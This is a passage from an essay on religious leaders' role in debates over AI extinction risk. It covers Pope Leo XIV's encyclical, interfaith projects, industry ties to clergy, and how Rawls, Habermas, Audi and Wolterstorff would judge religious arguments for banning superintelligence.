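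Writers from several religions have tried to show what that reasoning contains. In ABP Live's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, an Indian opinion piece that welcomes Leo XIV's encyclical, a Hindu writer points to the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer that asks for a guided intellect rather than power or wealth. The writer concludes from it that people need wiser minds more than cleverer machines. A Muslim contributor to the Future of Life Institute's series of guest posts wants individuals and whole communities to remain free to refuse AI in their institutions and infrastructure. A Buddhist contributor warns against the promise of a future of almost effortless satisfaction, and David Zvi Kalman, a Jewish scholar, argues that Jewish thought has something distinct to say about AI.

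Some of this is only loosely related to extinction. If a person heeded the Buddhist warning and used AI less, the risk that a laboratory on another continent builds something uncontrollable would hardly change. The Muslim writer's demand that communities be free to refuse a technology is more relevant. A village can refuse to put AI in its school, but it can't opt out of a superintelligence that threatens everyone, so anyone who accepts this demand has a strong reason to oppose building superintelligence without communities' consent.

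The Hindu writer's piece deals most directly with duties to future people. The writer observes that the unintended consequences of AI could cross borders and generations, and could affect civilisation. If the technology can affect all humanity, the writer argues, then all religions share a duty to protect humanity, and they can work on it together without agreeing about God. This partly answers the worry that a government minister who consulted several religions would hear only contradictions. But atheists also want humanity to survive, and agreement on that aim would not settle whether a one per cent risk of extinction was worth taking for a cure for cancer, or whether the minister should license a particular AI system.

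Leo XIV described the Church's contribution as a wisdom about human beings, beginning with the belief that every person is unique and irreplaceable. Few people on any side of the AI debate would openly deny this. It would still matter against the claim that human extinction would be no great loss if more capable machines took our place, because on the pope's view nothing could replace the people who died.

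A secular ethicist can make the same point, and some people would rather hear it from one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, doubts that religion is the best source of help with the ethics of AI. In *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, she suggests that Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there were none, and is now trying religion to cope with the ambiguity. If she is right about the companies' motives, their interest in religion is poor evidence that religion has the answers.

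The word "existential" is also ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute recommends religions partly for their experience with existential questions about purpose, personhood and power. These questions are existential in the sense that they concern the meaning of a human life. A rabbi may have spent forty years helping people with them and still be no better than his neighbours at judging whether humanity will survive.

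A religious tradition can more plausibly offer practice in giving things up. Observant Jews stop work on the Sabbath even when the work would be profitable, and Muslims fast during Ramadan even when food is available. They have experience of forgoing things they could do and would benefit from, which engineers and investors in a race get little of. That experience does not establish whether AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping, but it is evidence against the claim that people will always do whatever they can.

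Religious speakers may also notice things that others miss. Leocadie Lushombo, a theologian who appeared with Leo XIV and Olah, spoke about the mines in the Global South that supply minerals for data centres, according to the USCCB report. Secular campaigners talk about mining too, but the organisers of an AI conference might not have invited them.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, is an atheist who values Pope Leo XIV's contribution to the debate about AI. According to The Week's *Pope tackles AI in encyclical celebrating humanity*, he told the New York Times that the pope was "really doing the Lord's work here, and I say that as an atheist". Epstein already does for non-religious students much of what clergy do for religious ones, so he is probably friendlier to a pope than most atheists are. But his praise also suggests that much of what Leo says about AI makes sense to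 someone who doesn't believe in God. This is a reason to listen to the pope, though perhaps a weaker reason to let him argue from doctrine.

### Reaching people whom experts do not

Many more people listen to sermons than read papers on AI safety. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Higgins that churches are very good at giving people a way to advocate for their vision of the common good, especially in places like the Midwest, where she lives. She said that when people become frightened about the institutions they depend on, pastors try to find a voice for their communities.

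Secular organisations concerned about AI have started to work with religious groups. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, announced a project with AI and Faith, an organisation of religious scholars and technologists. According to the institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), religious leaders are among the most trusted people in many communities and often want to discuss AI, but lack good material. The partners planned to produce courses, discussion guides and short videos for them. For the first year they chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, both near large technology companies. They also planned a website where members of congregations could find and join public consultations on AI.

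The Future of Life Institute paid for that project and runs a wider programme of its own. In November 2024 it helped organise a meeting in Abuja at which Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that clergy should take the lead on Nigeria's approach to AI. In July 2025 it supported a two-day meeting in Nairobi for 25 African bishops and archbishops. That September it worked with the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu organisation, on an event in Haridwar that brought Indian politicians and spiritual thinkers together with AI experts. It also supports a Latter-day Saint initiative on AI, which held a conference in Salt Lake City in November 2025.

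Clergy can reach many people, which is a reason to give them a message to spread but not a reason to listen to them. Fauria (2026), in *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*, describes a video that Isabel Thurston, a Catholic comedian, made of herself and a friend drinking margaritas while they studied the encyclical. More than three million people viewed it on Instagram, but an audience of that size doesn't qualify Thurston to estimate the probability of extinction. Reach also spreads mistakes as easily as good information. The signatories of the 2023 British letter acknowledged that knowledge of AI was lacking across civil society and especially in faith communities, so the preachers with the largest audiences may need the most help before they speak.

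Clergy can also tell policymakers what their congregations fear, which is a reason to hear from them. Hutchinson told Higgins that in about 50 years of preaching he had never known his congregation to be as anxious about anything, including wars and the economy, as they are about AI. A legislator could learn something from him about how frightened people are, and of what. But he is describing one small congregation, and its fear is not evidence that the danger is real.

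The Future of Life Institute says it wants religious groups to voice their own concerns, but it also has a position it would like them to adopt. Its president, Max Tegmark, went to the Vatican in October 2024 to urge the Catholic Church to draw a line between useful AI tools and what the institute calls the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". In September 2025 he joined the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio at another Vatican workshop, which produced an appeal to Leo XIV calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Lobbying the pope is not improper, but when clergy repeat the institute's arguments after attending its events, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

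### Independence from the companies

Olah, a founder of Anthropic, told the Vatican that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Companies have to make money and keep up with their rivals, governments add geopolitical pressure, and employees have pride and ambition. He said that even sincere people will bend under these influences. He therefore wanted critics outside the industry who would tell the companies when they were failing, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

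This argument applies directly to existential risk, even though Olah did not mention extinction. A chief executive whose company would lose its lead if it stopped has a strong motive to believe that the danger is small. A bishop does not have this motive, because he presumably owns no shares in the company and his income does not depend on when it makes its next release.

Many other people are independent too, including judges, trade unionists and most philosophers. Religious bodies have the advantage of their own members, buildings and money, so an AI company would find it hard to threaten them with the loss of a grant. But some of them are closer to the industry than Olah's phrase suggests. Google hosted the meeting that produced the 2023 British letter, although the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Pontifical Academy for Life funded it. Church leaders have met executives from Google,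 LinkedIn and other companies for nearly a decade in the Minerva Dialogues, according to the USCCB report. AI and Faith has advisers who work or used to work at Microsoft. Its executive director, Greg Cootsona, and two of its experts, David Zvi Kalman and Brian Green, took part in Anthropic's first meeting with faith leaders on the "moral training" of Claude.

None of this shows that anyone has changed his opinion to please a company. A critic has to talk to engineers to understand what they are making. The greater danger is that he will come to rely on them for his facts. Even with no financial tie to Anthropic, a bishop who learned everything he knows about AI from the company would find it hard to notice if it underestimated a risk. Olah asked for *informed* critics, and the Vatican workshop with Hinton, Bengio and Russell is a better model for informing them than a briefing from a single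 company.

Churches also have their own interests. Robert Orsi, a historian of religion at Northwestern University, told Fauria that Leo XIV's approach comes at a crucial time for a church reckoning with sexual abuse by its clergy. He thinks many people who had moved away from the Church are now wondering whether it has something to say to the modern world. The Church could therefore gain from speaking about AI whether or not its warnings are correct. Its incentive differs from a company's, so the Church and companies can usefully check each other.

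### Whether companies gain moral cover

AI companies might invite clergy to advise them because it makes the companies look responsible. Religious and ethics leaders helped with Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. A customer who hears this could easily assume that those leaders approve of Claude, and a legislator might feel less need to regulate a company that takes such advice, even if the advice doesn't change what the company builds.

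The Faith-AI Covenant has attracted this criticism. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held the covenant's first round table in New York on 30 April 2026, in partnership with Shields, who once worked for Google and Facebook and now runs the technology firm Precognition. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists the New York Board of Rabbis, the mosque Masjid Muhammad, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and Won Buddhism of Manhattan among the other participants. Shields wants the meetings to produce norms that companies will follow, though the covenant will not be legally binding.

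Chowdhury told the Associated Press that such efforts were at best a distraction, and at worst diverted attention "from things that really matter". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that people in the discussion assume companies will build these systems and ask only how to make the result good. Baker wants people to ask whether to build them at all. The objection matters more for superintelligence than for a chatbot that comforts the bereaved, because whether to build superintelligence may be the most important moral question there is. Olah's speech is open to the same objection, because he reported that Anthropic and the religious leaders it had consulted shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well".

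Others criticised the Vatican for putting Olah on the platform, according to Fauria. Green defended the decision in a comment in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*. He said Olah was probably the right person for the Church to choose from the industry. Green knows the field well, but he had also advised Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge.

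Brian Boyd, who works with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, takes a more mixed view of the companies. He told the Associated Press that their approach had "some aspect of PR", but that they were also recognising a moral obligation, if late, and that some people in them were earnestly questioning. Shields thinks that most people building AI want to do it right, and that regulation cannot keep up with them. If both are right, a rabbi who refuses to meet the companies loses a chance to influence people who might listen.

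Leo XIV's statements with Olah beside him are a better defence than anyone's good intentions. He called for AI to be disarmed, and in the encyclical he was presenting, he asked for robust laws and independent oversight. He also wrote that making AI more moral would not be enough if a few people determined its morality, a criticism that applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. A company looking for an endorsement would not have written that. Still, the encyclical is about 42,300 words long, and more people have probably seen a photograph of the pope greeting Olah than will ever read it.

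The New York meeting is harder to defend in this way because the participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This helps people speak frankly, but it also means that outsiders can't find out whether a particular rabbi told OpenAI that it was moving too fast, or what OpenAI replied. The Associated Press found it unclear how far companies act on what they hear from faith leaders. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said that religious communities see priorities differently, which leaves a company some freedom to follow whichever advice suits it. Religious groups could reduce the problem by publishing their own advice after each meeting and by insisting beforehand that the agenda include whether anyone should build superintelligence.

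## The view that religious reasons are welcome on conditions

If a religious group publishes advice on superintelligence, some of its reasons will probably come from doctrine that most readers do not share. Supporters of the conditional view would let the group publish those reasons, but they think somebody owes the rest of the public a different kind of reason before the advice becomes law. They disagree about who owes it and when.

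The condition rests on the idea of public reason, which requires people to justify political decisions by reasons that citizens of different beliefs could accept. The state enforces laws even on people who voted against them. If the only argument for a law is that God forbids what it bans, an atheist has to obey the law even though she could accept the argument only by changing her mind about God. The philosophers John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Robert Audi each proposed a rule to prevent this.

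### Rawls's proviso

Free people come to hold different religions and philosophies, and argument does not resolve their differences. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls these belief systems comprehensive doctrines. He wants citizens to settle fundamental political questions by relying instead on political values, such as equal basic liberties, the common defence and the general welfare. A person who proposes a rule must think it at least reasonable for others to accept it as free and equal citizens. Calvin's reason for wanting Michael Servetus dead fails this test, because Servetus, whom the Geneva authorities burned for heresy in 1553, could understand the reason but could not reasonably be expected to accept it.

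Rawls allows people to bring a religious doctrine into political discussion at any time, provided that in due course someone presents political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. He calls this condition the proviso. He deliberately leaves open whether the political reasons must come on the same day or later, and who has to supply them, saying that people must work this out in practice and in good faith. He sets no standard for the religious argument itself, which need not be logical or supported by evidence. A bishop could therefore support a policy by reading out the whole story of the Tower of Babel, as long as a sufficient political reason for the policy followed.

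In Rawls's view, the American campaigns against slavery and for civil rights met the proviso, even when their language was religious, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He admits in a footnote that he doesn't know whether the abolitionists or Martin Luther King thought they were meeting it. It is easy to say in retrospect that a just cause met the proviso, but that gives speakers little guidance while the argument is still going on.

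A more useful example is Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, who argued against abortion in 1986 by appealing to public peace, human rights and commonly accepted moral standards. Rawls counts this as public reasoning without saying whether the argument succeeds, since a reason can meet the condition and still be a bad one.

The proviso applies only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Whether a company may risk everyone's life seems to be a matter of basic justice. Which tests a laboratory should run before it gets a licence probably isn't, so a church could argue about the tests in any terms it liked.

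Rawls puts secular moral philosophies on the same level as religions, so a secular argument does not automatically count as a political reason. Suppose someone defends superintelligence on the grounds that only the total happiness in the universe matters, and that machines could have more of it than people. She is appealing to a comprehensive doctrine, as a preacher would, and she too owes the public a political reason.

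Preventing extinction easily qualifies as a political aim. Rawls thinks of a political society as cooperation that continues indefinitely, and says the idea of a set date for ending it is foreign to that conception. Freeman, in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, includes citizens' security among the shared interests on which Rawls's political values rest. A church that asks a government to prevent human extinction is therefore asking for something that public reason already supports. The proviso makes more difference when a church has some other objection to superintelligence, or claims to know from scripture how the future will turn out.

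### Whether the proviso covers a television debate

Rawls applies public reason to what he calls the "public political forum", which consists of judges giving decisions, government officials (especially legislators and chief executives), and candidates for office with their campaign managers. Churches, universities and scientific societies belong to the "background culture", where people may argue as they please. He places newspapers, television and radio between the two, and says that public reason does not apply to "media of any kind".

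A rabbi who gives only religious reasons in a televised debate with a computer scientist therefore breaks none of Rawls's rules, and neither does the broadcaster that invites her. Anyone who cites Rawls to keep clergy off a programme about superintelligence has misread him. He writes that some people who seem to reject public reason really want full and open discussion in the background culture, and he agrees with them.

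The answer may change if the guest holds public office or is running for it. Rawls defines the forum mainly by who is speaking, and he includes candidates' public speeches. A government minister on the same programme would presumably still have to give public reasons. Bishops in the House of Lords are a harder case because they are both legislators and religious leaders, and viewers may not know in which role they are speaking. These bishops would be wise to give a public reason whenever they argue for a bill they will vote on.

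Rawls also asks ordinary citizens to imagine they are legislators, consider which laws they would pass and why, and reject candidates who ignore public reason. He calls this a duty of civility and says it is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech. If the rabbi convinces a viewer that superintelligence offends God, she should look for a public reason before she votes for a ban, but nobody may force her to.

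### Habermas's translation requirement

Habermas thought that Rawls still asked too much of ordinary believers. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), he distinguishes informal public debate from the work of parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations. People may give religious reasons in informal debate even if they cannot find secular versions of them, but only secular reasons count inside the institutions. He wants parliamentary rules to let the leader of the house strike religious justifications from the official transcript.

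He also rejects Rawls's limit to fundamental questions as unrealistic, because people can turn almost any controversial legal issue into a question of principle. A dispute over the details of an AI licence could easily become one about property rights or the right to life.

A believer may leave the translation to others, and non-religious citizens are supposed to help with it by taking seriously the possibility that a religious speech contains something true. On this view, a computer scientist who laughs at a bishop's remark about Babel fails in his duty, and so does a legislator who cites Genesis to justify a clause in a bill.

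Habermas thinks a secular society would lose something if it discouraged religious speech. He says religious traditions are especially good at putting moral intuitions into words, and a non-religious listener may recognise an intuition she had buried. His 2001 speech "Faith and Knowledge" gives an example. According to Genesis, God made human beings in his own image, and they are free although he created them. Habermas drew from this a warning about genetic engineering that an atheist can assess without believing the story: a person who designed another person would have a kind of power over her that no equal should have.

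A bishop's religious language may therefore be useful even if others later restate his argument without it. But Habermas claims only that others can learn from religious speakers under certain circumstances. He does not show that they will learn anything about AI.

In return, he expects believers to accept that secular reasons have priority in politics, and to relate their faith to what he calls the "institutionalized monopoly on knowledge" of scientific experts so that scientific progress cannot conflict with that faith. A bishop who met these conditions would leave forecasts of AI's capabilities to the people who study it. But the word "monopoly" suits AI poorly, since the experts disagree so much.

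### Audi's demand for secular reasons

Audi's condition depends on what a speaker is trying to do, wherever she speaks. In *The Role of Religious Considerations in the Public Discourse of Pluralistic Democracies* (2007), he defends the principle of secular rationale, under which citizens have a prima facie obligation not to advocate or support a law or policy that restricts human conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. A reason is secular if its force does not depend on God's existence, theology or religious authority, and adequate if it actually justifies the law or policy.

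"Prima facie" means that other considerations can outweigh the obligation. Audi says that people should make a religious appeal if nothing else would keep a Nazi out of power. He also presents the principle as a standard of good citizenship, so a person who ignores it stays within her rights, as does a person who gives nothing to charity. Koppelman (2012), reviewing Audi's later book *Democratic Authority and the Separation of Church and State*, wrote that the principle expresses a widely shared intuition.

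Audi's rule is stricter than Rawls's. It applies to an ordinary citizen who goes on television to call for a ban on superintelligence, and it covers minor restrictive laws as well as fundamental ones. She must also have a secular reason when she speaks, whereas Rawls would let it come later.

Audi bases the rule on what makes coercion acceptable. In *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), he argues that the state may compel people to do only what they would do of their own accord if they were fully rational and well informed. He thinks people will resent having to obey a law for reasons that could not persuade them even if they met those conditions, and that a liberal state exists partly to prevent this resentment.

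In the same article, he asks speakers to be sincere, meaning that at least one of their secular reasons should be strong enough that they would act on it alone. A group that wanted to make circumcision compulsory for religious reasons, for example, should not cite cancer statistics that its own members find unconvincing. Habermas rejects this requirement because only the reasons that people state in public affect what institutions decide. He is right that a good argument for banning superintelligence does not get worse when a bishop offers it insincerely, but legislators still have some reason to care about the bishop's motives. If the bishop's real objection is that the project offends God, no safety test will change his mind, and legislators will waste time if they try to satisfy him with better tests.

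Audi also points out that an argument can be religious without mentioning God. One of his examples is the argument that contraception is wrong because it thwarts the natural purpose of sex. Someone might establish that purpose by observation, but it is hard to see why thwarting it would be wrong unless nature reveals what God intends.

People make similar arguments about AI, such as "It is hubris to build a mind greater than our own." This argument uses no religious vocabulary, but that is not enough to make it secular. If the machine were safe and useful, building it would be hard to condemn unless human beings have a proper place that they ought not to leave, and the usual authority for that idea is religious.

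Many philosophers would require less than Audi does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes a weaker version of the rule, in which a citizen needs only a plausible secular justification that she is prepared to offer. She doesn't have to be persuaded by it herself, but competent people who don't share her religion must be able to take it seriously.

### Whether the condition is unfair to believers

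Nicholas Wolterstorff, one of Rorty's critics, made the best-known case against these rules in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), written with Audi. He argued that many religious people believe they are obliged to base their decisions about justice on their faith. In a passage that Habermas quotes, he wrote that religion, for them, is not "about something other than their social and political existence". Requiring them to find a separate secular basis for their politics makes them live in a way their religion forbids, while an atheist can say what she thinks.

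Wolterstorff also complained that people can spot religious reasons "from a mile away" but usually miss comprehensive secular ones. This is a serious problem in debates about risk. A government minister might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction because the expected benefits of AI outweigh that risk. She would be applying a contested moral theory, but few members of parliament would think of asking her to translate it.

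His own proposal is to let citizens and legislators use whatever reasons they have and then vote. The losers need not agree with the result, but he says they acquiesce unless they find it truly appalling.

*On the Proper Roles of Secular Reason and Religious Reason* notes that much of Wolterstorff's discussion is about ordinary legislation, although Rawls, his main opponent, limits public reason to the constitutional level. Some of Wolterstorff's criticism therefore does not apply to Rawls's view. It is more relevant to Audi, whose rule covers every law that restricts conduct.

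Habermas finds the charge of unfairness compelling, and it is one of his main reasons for freeing ordinary citizens, but not officials, from the duty to translate. He thinks majority rule turns into repression if a religious majority passes laws and refuses to give reasons that the minority can assess. People cannot compromise over salvation as they can over money, which everyone wants and which can be divided.

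A devout legislator still bears the burden that Wolterstorff describes, but it is easier to defend than if the state imposed it on all believers, because she chose to stand for office. The bishops in the House of Lords are in a stranger position, since they have seats because they are bishops but would have to justify laws without relying on religious reasons.

Some philosophers defend restraint because they think it keeps the peace. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that restraint also causes anger. Many believers think their duty to obey God overrides other duties, so they would resent a rule against acting on it. In a country as religious as the United States, that resentment might be at least as great as the resentment that restraint prevents.

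The Immanent Frame's *An ideal of conscientious engagement* argues that citizens and legislators should do their best to find reasons that others will find persuasive, but that some people will always live under laws they think they have adequate reason to reject. The same standard applies to religious and secular reasons. A bishop who wanted to ban superintelligence would have to try seriously to persuade atheists, but he could keep supporting the ban if he failed.

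### Neuhaus's complaint and Stout's alternative

Richard John Neuhaus, a Lutheran pastor who later became a Catholic priest, complained in *The Naked Public Square* (1984) that Americans were trying to conduct public business without religion or the values based on it. He thought the state or some substitute for religion would then fill the public square. Comment, a Christian magazine, describes the same idea as a kind of neutrality in which the state empties the square of every worldview that resists rational discussion.

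Rawls does not want to remove religion from public life in this sense, since his limits on religious argument do not apply to churches or the media. Neuhaus also wanted limits on religious politics. He criticised the religious right of his day for making public claims on the basis of private truths, and he thought public decisions needed public arguments. This puts him closer to the conditional view than the title of his book suggests.

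He is still right to worry about what fills the gap. A parliament that discussed only economic growth, national security and the probability of disaster would still be acting on some view of what human life is for, without ever having examined it.

In *Democracy and Tradition* (2004), Jeffrey Stout, the scholar of religion who had answered Rorty, instead wanted people to state their real reasons in their own terms, listen to each other, and criticise each other's arguments from within. On his view, a speaker can respect a Baptist and an atheist as individuals by offering each a different reason.

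Rawls had already rejected the idea of justifying a law to each group separately, because it gives citizens no shared basis for the law. Suppose Catholics supported a ban on superintelligence because of an encyclical, while engineers supported it because of test results. Stout could accept that, but Rawls would still want a justification addressed to everyone as citizens. He might well be asking for too much in an emergency. If the danger were real and urgent, it would be odd to reject a ban that everyone accepted just because their reasons differed.

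Candour also lets listeners learn what would change a speaker's mind. But a legislator may understand everyone's reasons perfectly and still not know which can justify a law.

### Three sentences about superintelligence

Suppose a bishop who holds no public office argues for a ban on superintelligence, first in a broadcast debate and then as a witness at a parliamentary hearing. He says building it repeats Babel and offends God. He also says no company may risk the lives of people who never agreed. A pastor who opposes the ban replies that God will not let humanity end. Legislators then want to write each of these claims into a law as its stated justification.

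| | Broadcast debate | Parliamentary hearing | Text of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | All three allowed | Consent allowed; Babel and God's protection need political reasons in due course | Consent only |
| Habermas | All three allowed | Consent counts; the leader of the house could strike out the other two | Consent only |
| Audi | Consent allowed; Babel needs an adequate secular reason; God's protection allowed against a ban | Same as in the broadcast debate | Consent only |
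| Wolterstorff | All three allowed | All three allowed | Legislators may rely on all three |

The sentence about consent passes everywhere, even when a bishop says it, because the rules apply to reasons and not to the people who give them. Passing means only that others can assess the sentence. Taken literally, it would stop airlines from flying over houses, since the people below never agreed to the small risk of a crash. The bishop would have to explain why superintelligence is different, perhaps because the possible harm is much greater, and he would need evidence that the company is putting lives at risk.

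The hearing is the hardest setting to judge because the committee members are officials but the bishop is not, and Rawls leaves open who must supply the political reason. The sensible reading is that any member who adopts the bishop's argument about Babel must supply one.

Habermas wants religious arguments translated into secular language before they reach parliament. If the leader of the house applied Habermas's rule strictly, the bishop could mention Babel to reporters outside the building, but the record of his evidence would omit it. This would be awkward for a committee that had invited him because it wanted to learn what religious people think. The committee could instead keep his words in the record but leave them out of the reasons for its recommendations, which would serve Habermas's purpose better than deleting them.

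Audi's rule requires the bishop to have an adequate secular reason in both the studio and the committee room, because in both he is asking the state to restrict what other people do. He could meet this requirement by also offering his argument about consent, if that argument is good enough.

The pastor's sentence is a prediction, and Rawls expects public justification to rely on evidence and facts open to public view. The pastor could say instead that extinction is very unlikely, but then he would need ordinary evidence, and his own reason for believing it would no longer be part of the argument. Rawls also lets a non-believer argue from the pastor's premises, provided she says openly that she doesn't share them. She might point out that God promised Noah that he would never again destroy every living thing, but did not promise to stop people from doing it.

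Audi's rule applies to people who want to restrict conduct, and he explicitly allows people to support expanding liberty for purely religious reasons. The pastor, who wants to leave companies free, may therefore campaign against the ban for religious reasons alone, but the bishop needs a secular reason to campaign for it.

That asymmetry usually makes sense, because the state must justify coercing people but not leaving them alone. It makes much less sense when leaving a company alone could lead to everyone's death. Audi says rational citizens may properly resent being coerced because of someone else's religious convictions, and they could just as properly resent being put in danger because of them. Anyone who accepts Audi's rule for a ban on superintelligence should therefore expect the pastor to have a secular reason too.

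Wolterstorff would let a legislator vote for the ban because of the story of Babel, but a constitution might still prevent her from writing that story into the statute. The First Amendment, for instance, forbids Congress from establishing a religion.

### What translation loses

The sentences about Babel and consent support the same ban but express different objections, so the second is not a translation of the first. If everyone on earth agreed to the project, that would answer the objection about consent but not the objection that the project offends God.

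A closer secular translation would begin with the desire of Babel's builders in Genesis to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. It could say that people who seek unlimited power tend to overlook its dangers. A risk analyst can use that claim because she can compare it with the record of past projects. But the translation still leaves out God, whom believers consider the subject of the story.

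It may also be hard to tell when a translation is complete. The Immanent Frame's *“Recognizing” religion* questions whether anyone can clearly separate faith from public reason, because religion is part of public reason's history and still gives it content. Leo XIV's claim that every person is irreplaceable is an example. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify it without religion, and it would count as a secular reason on Audi's test only if someone can.

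How much the loss matters depends on the decision. If legislators are considering whether to license a system that might kill everyone, a believer and an atheist can both argue that the risk is too high, and the believer loses little by leaving out Genesis. If engineers found a way to make superintelligence safe and everyone agreed to it, the believer's only remaining objection might be that it offends God. Rawls, Habermas and Audi would all let him say so in public, but none of them would accept it as a sufficient reason for a ban.

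## How the objection is put in news and broadcast debates

Rawls would let a rabbi argue from scripture on television, but his rules do not cover how the presenter introduces her. The presenter's question frames the issue, making some considerations seem relevant and others not. If he asks whether clergy should be telling engineers what to do, viewers will listen for signs that she understands engineering. If he asks who has the right to risk everyone's lives, they will listen for a moral argument, even if her answer is the same.

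Journalists and commentators have used five frames for religious voices on AI since late 2025. A frame can be accurate and still omit what would settle the question. Most of the examples concern Pope Leo XIV and come from American outlets, so they don't reliably show how often journalists use each frame or how they treat imams or rabbis.

### "Stay in your lane"

People can object that a pope is speaking outside his expertise without using the phrase "stay in his lane." *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted in May 2026, reports Jeremy Nixon's reaction to the encyclical. Nixon, who used to work in Google's central AI lab and helped found AGI House, a group house for AI researchers in San Francisco, said of the Church, "They couldn't have a position on it, because they don't understand it." New Lines Magazine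 put a similar thought as a question when it described people's surprise at the encyclical's popularity: "Why would the views of a religious figure on tech issues matter?"

Nixon also complained that the encyclical read like the policy documents that think tanks and regulators had been passing around for years, with no independent perspective. This fits badly with his first complaint. If he is right, the encyclical's writers presumably understand AI about as well as regulators do, and he would have to exclude regulators from the debate too. A lack of originality is a reason to skip the encyclical, but it does not show that the pope has no standing to write one.

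Nixon also speaks outside his own field. He told the newspaper that AI would achieve what many religions say their gods can do, and that its capabilities were "something analogous to the Second Coming". He has no obvious qualification to make these comparisons, and nobody asked him for one. He runs a start-up trying to automate the creation of AI, so he has a stake in how seriously people take the industry's critics.

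Some Catholics answer the objection with a comparison. Word on Fire recalls the film *On the Waterfront*, in which a priest stands beside a murdered dock worker and urges the other men to defy the local mob boss. Someone throws rotten fruit at him and shouts, "Get off the dock, Father!" A reader who accepts the comparison will take any question about a bishop's technical knowledge as intimidation, even if the question is reasonable.

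Other readers, in finance and policy, were treating Pope Leo's first encyclical as an analysis of regulation within a day of its release, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*.

### Science against faith

*Pope warns of the dangers of AI* (Searle, 2026), published on the British satirical website NewsBiscuit on 27 September 2026, has Leo XIV warn people about "believing in an omnipresent oracle that lives in a cloud". The joke depends on the idea that a man who prays is in no position to accuse anyone else of credulity. It works well as a joke but would fail as an argument, because a warning can be correct even if the person giving it is wrong about other things.

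Anna Rowlands, who spoke at the launch of the encyclical, concedes in Open Forum's *How the Pope took on AI* that the Vatican has a "chequered history" in its theological responses to science and medicine. That history is a good reason to check what a pope says about a scientific question.

The pope wants people to take scientists' warnings about extinction seriously. Lotz (2026), in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*, reports that on 28 September the pope also criticised Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for wanting no limits and no government regulation. Geoffrey Hinton and the pope were on the same side that week, so a producer would have had trouble presenting the debate as science against faith.

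Believers also frame the issue this way. In May, Blaze Media's *The real AI danger is not godless machines but godless men* said the problem was the people who build AI, called many of them "godless", and argued that a biblical worldview would restrain them. But Christian belief does not reliably make people cautious about technology. The investor Peter Thiel calls himself a Christian and warns against slowing it down. A devout chief executive would also face the same pressure from rivals and shareholders as an atheist one.

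Not everyone online heard the encyclical as faith speaking against reason. Associated Press' *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes a video that the Instagram account Saint Hoax posted for its more than three million followers, with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Another user joked about feeling "the atheism leaving my body" when the pope compared AI to the Tower of Babel. These jokes shouldn't be read as conversions, but the people who made them clearly did not think they had to choose between the pope and their own unbelief.

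### Marc Andreessen's reply to the pope

On Friday 7 November 2025, Pope Leo XIV wrote on X that the Church calls on the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Over the weekend Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed OpenAI and Mistral AI, reposted the message with a picture of a sceptical-looking GQ journalist. She had recently asked the actress Sydney Sweeney about a controversial jeans advertisement, and the picture had become a popular way to mock people who ask moral questions. Andreessen later deleted the post, but a Gizmodo editor had seen it, according to the site's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025). By Monday the campaign group Tech Oversight Project had issued a press release about the episode, *ICYMI* (2025), with the headline "Big Tech Thinks It's Bigger Than God".

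The picture contained no argument. Andreessen presumably meant that the pope was a scold, which is a complaint about the pope's manners and doesn't settle whether engineers should do what the pope asked.

Andreessen does make an argument in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which Clarence-Smith quotes in *The first American pope*: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". This is a moral claim, and it may be partly true, since a delay could keep patients from getting a cure. But the pope had not asked for a delay. Anyone who counts the deaths a slowdown would cause also has to count the deaths a catastrophe would cause, and weighing the two is a fair description of moral discernment.

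Accounts of the reaction differ. *The Pope Offers Wisdom*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, quotes several users who thought the technology world had turned against Andreessen. Gizmodo wrote that his defenders might have outnumbered his critics, but neither source counted the responses.

The dispute also came up on TBPN, a technology talk show, where one host said people shouldn't just call anyone who points out a harmful side effect a "decel" (short for decelerationist, someone who wants to slow technology down). A programme that followed this modest standard would at least have to discuss whether the side effect was real.

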